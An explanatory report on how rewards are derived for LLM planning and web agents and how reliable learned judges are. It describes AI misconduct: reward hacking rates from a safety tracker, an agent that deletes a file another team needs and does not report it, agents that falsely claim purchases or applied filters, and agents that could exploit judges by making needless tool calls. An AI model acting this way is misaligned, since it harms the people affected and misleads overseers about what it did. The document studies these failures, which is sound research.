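In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates vary widely among newer models: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

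Gray Swan considers an agent to be cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a line it should have respected. In one example from Faisal's report, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A rule that checked only the free space would have given the agent full marks.

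## How can a reward be derived from reference plans, demonstrations and trial runs?

A validator needs a formal description of the task, and its verdict alone can't be used to rank plans that fail. Researchers have tried to address these limitations by using data from stored solutions, trial runs started partway through a plan, a classical planner's labels for single actions, and pairs of successful and failed attempts.

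### Similarity to a reference plan

Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2025), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, trained a language model on example plans and found that this alone did not make it a robust planner, especially on problems unlike the examples. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that gives a failed plan partial credit for resembling a reference solution. The measure of resemblance is the Longest Contiguous Common Subsequence (LCCS), the longest unbroken run of actions that both plans contain in the same order. The 2024 version of the paper gives the reward for a plan π as

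r(π) = 1 if π is valid

r(π) = |LCCS(π, π\*)| / |π\*| otherwise

where π\* is the reference plan and the bars stand for the number of actions.

The first line protects valid plans that differ from the reference. Suppose blocks A, B, C and D are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and C on D. The two parts are independent, so a planner can build either tower first. The reference starts with A: pick up A, stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on D.

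| Plan | Result | Longest shared run | Similarity alone | LCCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up C, stack C on D, pick up A, stack A on B | Valid | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pick up A, stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on B | Fails at the last action, since A is on B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pick up C, stack C on D, pick up A, stack A on D | Fails at the last action, since C is on D | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
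| Stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on D | Fails at the first action, since the hand is empty | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Similarity alone would rank a broken plan above a working one. The validity term prevents this, but it doesn't change how failed plans rank against each other. The second and third plans make the same mistake at the same point, and the third scores lower only because it builds the towers in the other order. The fourth plan cannot start, yet it gets the same score as a plan that was one action from success. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single reference biases the reward.

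The formula can also give full reward to a plan that misses the goal. If a plan copies all four reference actions and then lifts A off B again, it still contains the whole reference, so it earns 4/4, as much as a valid plan. Capping partial credit slightly below 1 would fix this.

In the Sussman problem, the LCCS reward gives 0.33 to all three unfinished plans that the previous section used to compare scales, although they are four, six and eight actions away from the goal. The scores are equal because each plan shares a run of two actions with the six-action reference.

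Huang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on a tenth of their set of problems with long solutions. The share of valid plans rose from 34.8% to 41.5%, and the share of executable plans, in which every action's preconditions hold, rose from 42.3% to 51.3%. The share of plans that ran but missed the goal therefore grew from 7.5% to 9.8%, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward that gives credit for correct stretches of a plan. These figures don't show how much of the change came from partial credit and how much from the validity term, and some of the gain may come from practice on long problems.

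SWE-RL, by Wei and colleagues, applies the same idea to code by rewarding patches for their similarity to a reference patch. According to Cao and colleagues, it brought open models with 70 billion parameters close to proprietary systems. The reward has the same weakness, since one wrong character can break a patch that otherwise matches the reference. Where a project has good tests, they could serve as the validity term.

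### Counting successes from the middle of a plan

Trial runs can score a step without comparing it to anything. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced the best-known version, for mathematics problems:

1. Take a written solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Let a language model, the "completer", finish the solution N times.
3. Compare each final answer with the known answer.
4. Turn the results into a label. The soft label is the share of runs that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one run succeeds and 0 if none does.

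In a planning problem, a validator or a success signal from the environment can replace the known answer.

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. They treat reasoning as planning, with each step of an argument as an action, and test the method on logic and mathematics questions. They count how many of K continuations from each step succeed and train a network to predict the count. A step's score is the predicted probability that at least C of the K continuations succeed, and a solution's score is the product of its step scores. The final reward is therefore learned from data-derived labels.

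A product of step probabilities favours short solutions, since six steps at 0.9 each give 0.53 and ten give 0.35. On its own, such a score would reward a planner for stopping early. Jiao and colleagues guard against this by using the step scores only to rank two solutions when both reach the correct answer, much as the validity term guards against it in LCCS. On LogiQA-v2, a set of logic questions, adding these ranked pairs to ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.5%.

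### Useful to whom?

A trial-run label measures how often a particular model succeeds from a given point, so it depends on the model as well as the step. Take two possible first actions in the Sussman problem: "unstack C from A", which starts the shortest plan, and "pick up B", a detour that costs two extra actions. Suppose a strong and a weak model each try to finish from both positions, with these invented success rates:

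| First action | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | 95% | 15% |
| Pick up B | 90% | 10% |

With enough runs, the soft labels approach these rates. The detour's label is then 0.90 with the strong model, six times the right action's label of 0.15 with the weak model. The strong model's labels for the two actions are nearly the same because it recovers easily from the detour.

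Hard labels lose even more information. They mark a step as good when any of its N runs succeeds, so if each run succeeds with probability p, the step gets a good label with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight runs from the weak model, the detour gets a good label 57% of the time, and the right action gets a bad one 27% of the time. More runs don't solve the problem, because with 64 the detour gets a good label 99.9% of the time. This matches the results in *Math-Shepherd*, where hard labels agreed with human judgement on 86% of 160 hand-checked steps when N was 4, and less often as N grew further. Soft labels got closer to the human ones with more runs.

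In mathematics, an outright error can also get a good label, because the completer may correct it. In planning, this depends on the setting. In a written PDDL plan, no later action can repair a failed precondition, so every continuation from an illegal step fails and the step is correctly labelled 0. In a live environment, however, an agent may get an error message and try something else. Its illegal action can then get a good label, as can any detour from which the agent recovers.

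Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, treat this dependence as a basic flaw, arguing that a step is correct or incorrect regardless of who continues from it. According to *SCAN* (2025), a network trained on such labels learns to estimate the completer's chance of success. But this chance is close to what reinforcement learning calls the value of an action under a policy, and it is useful to know if the same model will carry on with the plan. A weak planner, for example, may do better with a longer route that it can follow reliably. The objection is stronger when the labels are reused after training has improved the policy, when they are applied to a different policy, or when the aim is to find out where a plan went wrong.

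This distinction may explain two results that seem to conflict. In *Math-Shepherd*, a network trained on trial-run labels was better at choosing among many candidate solutions to harder mathematics problems than one trained on PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), networks trained on trial-run labels from about 500,000 problems, with eight runs per step, were much worse at locating specific errors than one trained on human labels. Choosing a solution mostly requires an estimate of success, while locating an error requires a judgement about the step itself. However, *Math-Shepherd*'s result may also be due to its training data, which was four times the size of PRM800K and came from models more like the ones in the test.

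### How noisy are trial-run labels?

The 86% agreement looks optimistic compared with later measurements. It came from grade-school problems and a 70-billion-parameter completer that had been trained on them. The labels were much worse when the training set excluded the questions being tested.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set, using seven Qwen models as completers. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. Larger models did no better. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%. A stronger completer is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct step, but also from an incorrect one.

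To fix this, they have a second language model read each successful run and check whether a later step corrects the one being tested. If so, the run counts as a failure for that step. In the best case this raised agreement from 61.0% to 71.0%, so nearly three labels in ten were still wrong. The check cannot fix the label of a correct step that was marked bad because the completer failed later for unrelated reasons. Xie and colleagues address this by training a network on the labels, replacing those that differ widely from its predictions, and training again. This assumes that the network is right more often than the label in those cases.

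Weak completers may also cause problems in training. Jiao and colleagues found that adding their ranked pairs slightly lowered a two-billion-parameter model's score on a hard mathematics benchmark, from 16.0% to 15.7%. They suspect the model solved too few of the problems for its trial runs to be informative. With a stronger seven-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 46.3% to 46.8%. Both changes are too small to support a firm conclusion.

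Trial runs also take a lot of compute. Eight runs from every step of a 16-step solution require 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. The completer starts from the middle step. If no run succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. Four rounds, or 32 continuations, are enough for 16 steps. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how the steps are then labelled, with every step before the first error counted as correct and every later step as incorrect.

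Marking every step after the first mistake as wrong suits proofs better than plans. An argument built on a false line is usually worthless, but a planner that has taken a detour can still make good moves afterwards. In the Sussman problem, "put down B" is the best action after a mistaken "pick up B", and marking it as wrong would teach the planner not to recover.

### Letting a classical planner label each step

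For problems in PDDL, a classical planner can replace the trial runs. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used one to label about a million steps on a five-level scale:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Its preconditions do not hold | 0 |
| It leads to a state from which the goal is unreachable (a dead end) | 0.25 |
| It forces the best remaining plan to revisit an earlier state (backtracking) | 0.5 |
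| It is legal but belongs to no optimal plan | 0.75 |
| It belongs to at least one optimal plan | 1 |

The program starts from the problem's initial state and draws several random actions, including impossible ones. It scores each action and turns the action into a sentence using a template. It then carries out the first action of an optimal plan and repeats the process in the new state until it reaches the goal. The optimal plans come from Fast Downward, a standard planning program, run in a configuration that guarantees the shortest solution.

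The resulting dataset, PDDL2PRM, has 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, with about eight alternatives for each state along the way. The domains include two versions of Blocksworld, Tower of Hanoi, Sokoban and package delivery. Pisano and Navigli kept one of the 11, Rooms, out of training. In Rooms, an agent must turn off all the lights in a building where each door breaks after one use, so a wrong turn can make the goal unreachable.

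They used the labels to train networks that judge reasoning steps. For most networks, they trained one version on an existing dataset and another on that dataset plus an equal amount of planning data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was already a judge, so they only trained it further on the planning data. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a mathematics solution, and MR-Ben does the same across several subjects, including medicine and logic. The scores are F1 values, which combine accuracy on faulty and on fault-free solutions.

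| Judge and original training data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben | PDDL test set | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 30.9 → 36.8 | 54.6 → 90.8 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 37.2 | 50.2 → 94.5 | 63.7 → 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* | 30.4 → 44.0 | 8.2 → 22.5 | 2.9 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 44.0 → 92.1 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

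The results on planning problems are striking, and the Rooms column suggests that what the judges learned carries over to an unseen domain. However, Rooms uses the same kind of template sentences as the training data, so it doesn't test the judges on a new style of text.

The evidence for mathematics is weaker. Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but this is a relative figure, and the judge trained on *Math-Shepherd* accounts for most of it. The other three gained between 0.1 and 2.4 points. On the hardest part of the benchmark, both judges trained on PRM800K did slightly worse with the planning data. The combined training sets were also about twice as large as the originals, and no comparison adds the same amount of other data. Planning data alone was a poor substitute for the original data, since a judge trained only on PDDL2PRM scored 18.4 on ProcessBench.

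These experiments test judges. They do not show whether a planner trained on the five-level scores would write better plans.

### Are the five levels evenly spaced?

Adjacent levels on the scale are 0.25 apart. This spacing matters because the networks train by regression, which fits the numbers themselves and not just their order. Pisano and Navigli test no other spacing. They find that regression works better than classification on PRM800K, which has three levels, but that doesn't show which values a planning scale should use.

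One way to check the spacing is to count the extra actions that a mistake causes. If d(s) is the length of the shortest plan from state s, an action that leads to state s′ adds 1 + d(s′) − d(s) extra actions. In the four-action version of Blocksworld, the planner can undo any action with its next one, and every action either fills or empties the hand. If the goal fixes the position of every block, every legal mistake therefore adds exactly two extra actions, so one level would be enough for all legal mistakes.

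In other domains the scale can even score a larger mistake higher than a smaller one. For example, a truck six moves from its destination might turn into a dead-end street and have to come back the same way. This adds two moves, and the turn scores 0.5 for backtracking. If the truck instead joins a one-way ring road, it makes twenty extra moves but never revisits a state, so that turn scores 0.75.

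The planner already has the information needed to avoid this. One could score a legal action as d(s) / (1 + d(s′)), which gives 1 for an optimal action, 0.75 for the dead-end street and 0.23 for the ring road. An action that leaves the goal unreachable would score 0.

The bottom of the scale is debatable too. In a written plan, an impossible action and an irreversible mistake both mean failure. For an agent that acts as it goes, an impossible action may only waste one attempt, while an irreversible one, such as paying for the wrong non-refundable flight, can ruin the task. Yet the scale gives the irreversible action the higher score. These doubtful levels have limited influence on training because most labels in the dataset are 0, 0.5 or 1. Few of the chosen domains have many dead ends, so the dataset also gives the judges few examples of the mistakes that matter most to an agent that acts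 as it goes.

### Learning from successes and failures

Web and travel tasks rarely come with a PDDL description, but they often produce a record of which attempts worked. Cao and colleagues describe a method by Song and colleagues in which an agent collects its own failed trajectories and contrasts them with expert ones. This comparison implies a scoring rule, so the expert does not have to state one.

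Demonstrations alone would not be enough to determine that rule, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Potential-based shaping also changes the rewards but not the best policy, so even perfect demonstrations cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Failures narrow the choice of reward by showing what should score less.

The usual way to infer a reward R from such pairs is to assume that the better trajectory τ₁ wins a comparison with τ₂ with probability

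σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and to choose R so that the observed results become likely. A separate network can represent R. Direct Preference Optimization avoids the extra network by setting R(τ) = β log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ)), where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. A trajectory's reward then depends on how much more likely the policy has become to produce it.

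The logarithm turns the reward into a sum over actions, so when two trajectories start with the same actions, the terms for those actions cancel. Suppose the expert solves the Sussman problem in six actions, and the agent unstacks C, puts it down, stacks A on B and stops. The first two actions are the same in both trajectories, so training acts only on the later ones, starting where the agent went wrong. However, the method doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones after that point. If a failed trajectory contains one mistake followed by ten sensible actions, training penalizes all eleven.

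Jiao and colleagues first trained a model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, without step scores, which raised its accuracy on LogiQA-v2 from 45.5% to 53.1%. This gain was about three times the further gain from adding step scores. The result comes from logic questions and may not hold for agent trajectories with dozens of actions, where a single verdict on the whole attempt gives much less information about each action.

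A reward inferred by contrasting successful and failed trajectories can also reflect incidental differences between them. It may penalise length if the agent's failures tend to be longer than the expert's successes, or favour the expert's writing style if it differs from the agent's. Taking both trajectories from the same policy, as in the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, reduces the risk of favouring a style but not the risk of penalising length.

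### Cost, noise and coverage

| Source of the score | Main cost | Main source of noise | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | One solution per problem | Good plans that look different | Problems with a stored solution |
| Trial runs | Several continuations per step | Luck, and the ability of the completer | Tasks that allow a restart midway and a check at the end |
| Planner labels | A formal model and computing time | Errors in the model, and coarse levels | Formal problems with fairly short plans |
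| Contrasted trajectories | A success and a failure for each comparison | Incidental differences within a pair | Tasks with a known outcome |

Labelling steps with trial runs takes far more computation than labelling them with a planner. Xie and colleagues labelled about a million steps with eight runs each, or roughly eight million continuations by a language model. Pisano and Navigli labelled about as many steps on ordinary processors, without sampling from a language model. They kept the problems small, mainly because long plans are hard for the judges to learn from. An optimal planner would also slow down sharply on much larger problems.

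Trial runs are also harder outside simulators because the environment has to be reset for each run. To label the fourth step of a web task with eight runs, a developer has to return the website to its state after that step eight times. This is easy with a test copy of a shop and close to impossible with a live booking system. Contrasted trajectories don't require resets, since the attempts can come from ordinary use.

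Labels from a classical planner are exact with respect to the PDDL model, but the dataset covers only some of the situations an LLM planner will meet. In Pisano and Navigli's method, the program always advances by an optimal action, so every labelled step starts from a state on an optimal path. The data therefore contains many first mistakes but nothing about what to do after one. Trial runs can start from any state the policy reached, including bad ones. A classical planner could also provide labels from these states if developers ran it from them, much as SLoSa does when it measures how far a failed plan was from the goal.

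## How does a learned reward model judge a plan, and how often is it right?

A learned reward model can score a plan without a formal description for a classical planner to use or a stored solution for comparison. It can also take into account qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Aghzal and colleagues mention style and other qualitative preferences, which language models absorb from the human text in their training data. However, the model's scores are predictions, and some are wrong.

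### Scores learned from preferences

A scalar model reads one whole trajectory and returns one number. It learns from pairs of trajectories in which one is preferred to the other. The standard training objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, uses the function σ from the previous section, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan-RewardBench, a test set for reward models. In one of its pairs, two agents have to draw a rectangle with a drawing tool. The better agent first leaves out a transparency value, then reads the error message, adds the value and finishes. The worse agent asks for the finished image, gets no image data, and sends the same request again.

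Suppose a scalar model scores the better trajectory 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, σ(−0.8) would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the better trajectory's score relative to the worse one's. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − σ, so it is 0.69 for the wrong ranking and 0.31 for the right one.

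The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 1.2 does not mean that the agent succeeded. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so an offset has no effect there if it is the same for every rollout of a problem. But no fixed cut-off separates successful trajectories from failures, which makes it harder for a developer to keep only the successful ones.

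### Outcomes, steps and future success

An outcome model learns from single trajectories with a known result. It predicts the probability p that the agent succeeded, so it makes sense to apply a cut-off to its output. The usual loss is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for a failure. A prediction of 0.8 therefore gives a loss of 0.22 if the agent succeeded and 1.61 if it failed.

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains web agents with an outcome model, a language model that reads the user's instruction, the agent's past actions and the final web page, then answers yes or no. The agent earns a reward of 1 if "yes" is the more probable answer. The model is not given the earlier pages, so it has to infer from the actions whether anything went wrong along the way.

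A process model reads the problem and the steps so far, and scores the latest step. It learns from step labels of the kinds described in the previous section, either with the same loss as an outcome model or by regression. Scoring a whole plan requires combining the step scores. *Q\** (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) allows the minimum, the maximum, the sum or the last score. If a planner takes a detour and recovers, its steps might score 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.2, which penalizes the plan for the detour even after it recovers, while the last score is 0.9. For programming problems, *Q\** uses the last score, because a bracket left open in one line of code may be closed in the next.

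A value model looks ahead and predicts whether the attempt will eventually succeed. Q\* combines it with a process model to guide a search. Each partial solution s gets the value

f(s) = g(s) + λ max Q(s, a)

where g(s) is the combined process score so far, Q(s, a) is the value model's prediction for a candidate next step a, and λ sets the balance between the two. The language model proposes six candidates, and the search extends whichever partial solution has the highest f. The value model trains on the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². The researchers tried several ways of producing the label y and found trial runs the most effective. They sampled completions from the step and used the best result, so y is 1 if any completion reached the right answer.

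Like the hard labels in the previous section, these labels would not distinguish a good start on the Sussman problem from a wasteful one. The value model would learn whether success is still possible, but not how many actions it will take. This matters less in mathematics and programming, where Wang, Deng and colleagues tested Q\*, because a long correct answer there is still correct.

### Judges that write before they choose

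A generative judge is a language model that writes a critique and then gives a verdict. Some developers train a model for this, for example by rewarding it when its verdict matches a known label, while others prompt a general model. In one *AJ-Bench* (2026) prompt, the judge receives one instruction and one trajectory and must look for errors and inconsistencies, then write an analysis followed by TRUE or FALSE. A training loop can turn that verdict into 1 or 0.

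Generative judges can also compare two trajectories. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a model not trained as a judge to score candidates in pairs, then submits the one with the highest overall score. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), some judges are themselves agents and can inspect the files produced by the agent they are judging.

| Form | What it reads | What it returns | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
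| Scalar model | One trajectory | A number with no fixed zero | Pairs with a preferred side |
| Outcome model | The task and a finished attempt | A probability of success, or yes or no | Attempts with known results |
| Process model | The task and the steps so far | A score for the latest step | Step labels |
| Value model | The steps so far and a possible next step | A forecast of success | Results of later steps |
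| Generative judge | One trajectory, or two together | A critique and a verdict | Labelled verdicts, or no extra training |

### How Plan-RewardBench tests judges

Plan-RewardBench has 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. The tasks belong to four families:

| Family | Pairs | What a good agent does |
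|---|---|---|
| Safety Refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests promptly, and harmless ones not at all |
| Tool-Irrelevance / Unavailability | 275 | Answers directly if no tool would help, and admits it if a needed tool is missing |
| Complex Planning | 484 | Covers every part of the task with the right tools and without needless calls |
| Robust Error Recovery | 361 | Works out why a tool call failed and changes something before trying again |

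About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by models such as Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1. For another 8%, a program inserted a standard fault, such as dropping a budget limit, swapping one item for a similar one, or repeating a failed call. The other 22% are edited versions. To make a near miss, the researchers had a language model slightly damage a top-scoring trajectory, aiming for a single fault. The model could change only the text that the agent shows the user, not the recorded tool calls or their outputs.

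Style and length therefore give a judge little help in telling preferred trajectories from rejected ones. In hard single-turn planning, for example, the preferred trajectories average 4,340 tokens and the rejected ones 4,355. Safety Refusal is an exception, because its rejected trajectories are almost twice as long on average, so a judge that simply picks the shorter one might do well.

Language models also supplied the "gold" labels. Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its family, and the median became its score. A further review handled large disagreements, and a final check compared the paired trajectories directly. The researchers dropped pairs that remained unclear. They list two models for this work, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so accuracy on Plan-RewardBench measures agreement with those two models.

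Human annotators checked 291 of the pairs. Two independently chose the better trajectory in each pair, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for Complex Planning to 0.86 for Safety Refusal. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. These are good figures, but they measure how well the two annotators agreed with each other, not how well they agreed with the panel.

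The preferred trajectory in a pair can still be bad. In one pair, a parent asks whether a storm will affect the drive to soccer practice, but the agents' only tools search for wallpaper. Both agents wrongly offer to look up the weather with "other tools". The rejected agent also asks which weather website the parent prefers, though it can't open any. A judge can rank this pair correctly without detecting that both answers are bad, but it would need to detect this in a training loop that scores trajectories one at a time.

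### How often the judges were right

A judge that guessed would score 50%. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested 21 models, and none averaged as high as 70%. Judges that see both trajectories at once can favour whichever comes first, so they were given every pair in both orders. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Judge | Type | Average | Safety | Irrelevance | Recovery | Single-turn easy | Single-turn hard | Multi-turn easy | Multi-turn hard |
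|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted | 69.96 | 55.88 | 63.73 | 73.75 | 84.55 | 74.68 | 68.35 | 68.77 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 69.21 | 58.53 | 66.91 | 69.78 | 79.86 | 74.05 | 70.31 | 65.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 69.07 | 78.43 | 75.55 | 67.31 | 81.08 | 67.25 | 66.36 | 47.53 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 68.54 | 84.80 | 69.73 | 69.39 | 83.85 | 62.18 | 63.99 | 45.82 |
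| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 66.46 | 56.86 | 65.45 | 75.35 | 64.93 | 70.57 | 70.64 | 61.44 |
| RRM-32B | Trained generative | 66.45 | 60.30 | 61.15 | 67.15 | 75.22 | 70.80 | 68.45 | 62.10 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | Prompted | 50.67 | 49.51 | 50.45 | 51.59 | 56.60 | 55.06 | 55.28 | 36.23 |

The averages don't reliably rank the top models. Each average gives the other seven columns equal weight, even though one column has 51 pairs and another has 361. By a rough calculation, the standard error of an average is about 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between Qwen-Plus and GPT-5. The best scalar model is therefore about as good as the best prompted one. Model size explains at most part of the differences in score, since a scalar model with 27 billion parameters averaged 52.78% and one with 7 billion averaged 66.96%.

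The differences between columns are more informative. GPT-5 was the best judge on safety refusals, at 84.80%, but scored 45.82% on hard multi-turn planning, which is indistinguishable from guessing with only 73 pairs in that column. Qwen-Plus had nearly the opposite profile. A developer who chose a judge by its average score could easily pick one that is useless for their task.

It is unclear why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so badly on hard planning. One possibility is that the preference in some pairs is a matter of taste. In one planning pair printed in full, the user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15, then has the agent solve an equation using that total, and later asks for a new solution with a total of 50. Both agents get the right answers, so a judge that looks only at the answers would have to guess which agent was rejected. The rejected agent loses one point out of five because it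 needlessly adds up the original numbers again.

Models related to the two that produced the labels may also have an advantage on some tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are close relatives of those two, and they have the two highest scores on Tool-Irrelevance. Shared tendencies could explain this, although they evidently did not help with hard planning.

Accuracy also falls as the input gets longer. It is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges do worse than chance. It falls most steeply for judges that compare two trajectories, perhaps because they have to read both at once. The results beyond 32,000 tokens must come from few pairs, though, because no single trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens and only two very long ones together can pass 32,000.

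The pattern differs when trajectories are grouped by number of turns, with accuracy peaking at 68.3% for 16 to 20 turns. Beyond 30 turns, the language-model judges still score 65.8%, while the scalar models drop to 52.0%. Long conversations with short tool outputs seem to be harder for scalar models than for judges that can write out their reasoning.

### Four recurring mistakes

Wang, Hu and colleagues also looked at what the judges got wrong and found four patterns.

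When the user changes a constraint partway through, weak judges often miss the change and prefer the agent that carries out the original plan well. If a traveller first asks for a hotel in Rome and then switches to Florence, such a judge may favour the agent that books a hotel in Rome.

**Crediting needless tool calls.** On tasks where no tool helps, judges often score a direct answer lower than one from an agent that calls tools anyway. The researchers call this "effort bias" and warn that agents could exploit it by making irrelevant calls.

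Judges have trouble telling an agent that fixes a failed call from one that repeats it unchanged, as the agent that kept requesting the same image did. They tend to give credit just for trying again.

Judges often fail to penalise a safety violation that comes after many helpful turns. In one example, an agent helps a hospital with a long series of harmless technical problems. The user then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the hospital's tablets, without a formal change request. The judge should prefer the agent that refuses over the one that writes the script. Judges also tend to prefer a refusal that blames missing tools over one that says the request is unacceptable.

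The judges made these errors while evaluating recorded trajectories. No agent was being trained on their judgements, so the errors are not observed exploits. A later section covers how such errors affect a policy during training.

### Judging web agents

People can judge whether a web agent completed its task by looking at the recorded pages. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled them for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On a sample labelled by two annotators, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

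The main measure is precision, the share of the trajectories a judge accepts that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful trajectories that the judge accepts. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The table also includes results from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tests newer judges on 292 of the trajectories.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The web benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
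| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Newer generative judges, 292 trajectories | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B, 292 trajectories | 65.3% | 88.0% |

The written rules were too strict. One task asked for the national park nearest to Maine's largest city, and an agent that replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park would fail because the rule accepted only the park's name. The GPT-4o judge, however, was too generous. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent had succeeded in 42.3% of tasks, compared with 50.0% according to the judge and 25.6% according to the rules.

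Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after adding it to the cart and reported that it had found the product, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed in its reasoning that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

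An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's account. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, and fell only to 60.7% when it was given just the agent's actions and reasoning. Adding the page's text structure to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%. One could instead remove the agent's own words from the input. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly report success, includes a test condition in which the judge is given only the user's requests and the tool outputs.

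The newer generative judges make the opposite trade-off. They are usually right when they accept a trajectory, but they reject between a third and two thirds of the real successes. The set-up may explain some of these rejections, because the judges had no screenshots and the researchers cut the agent's reasoning at each step to 400 characters. The judges return probabilities, so a cut-off below 0.5 would accept more trajectories. Rejecting successes matters less when collecting examples for an agent to copy than in reinforcement learning, where each rejected success gives the agent a wrong reward.

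Judges still struggle to detect side effects, such as unwanted purchases, which would make them poor guides for an agent that can spend someone's money. The newer generative judges had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of only 27% to 34% on side effects. Kev-4B, a small model built for such decisions, never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so at the usual cut-off it reported none. Only 19 trajectories had side effects, so these figures are uncertain. All the judges detected loops well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%.

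### Why 88% agreement can mislead

Some papers report much higher figures. *Weblica* (2026) trains web agents with a reward from GPT-4o, which reads the task, the actions and the screenshots. Its verdicts agreed with human verdicts 88% of the time. This can be consistent with the 69.8% precision in *AgentRewardBench*, because agreement also counts failures that the judge correctly rejects, and failures are often the majority.

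Kev-4B agreed with the experts on about 82% of its 292 trajectories, but more than a third of the trajectories it accepted had failed. About 92 of the 292 were successes, and its precision and recall imply that it accepted 81 of these along with 43 failures, and correctly rejected the other 157 failures. Because most of the trajectories failed, a judge that rejected all of them would agree with the experts 68% of the time.

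Judges of phone agents also score well by this measure. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 judges on 931 trajectories. On four of the benchmarks, the best judge was right between 88.3% and 95.1% of the time. A developer with a new task would not know which judge is best, so for each benchmark the researchers picked the judge that did best on the others. Its accuracy was 0 to 4.5 points lower than the best judge's.

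These judges often missed a success because they relied too much on the last screenshot and ignored earlier ones, or because the success left no visible evidence, for example when the agent had deleted an item from a database. A program that queried the database would detect the deletion, which even a better judge would miss.

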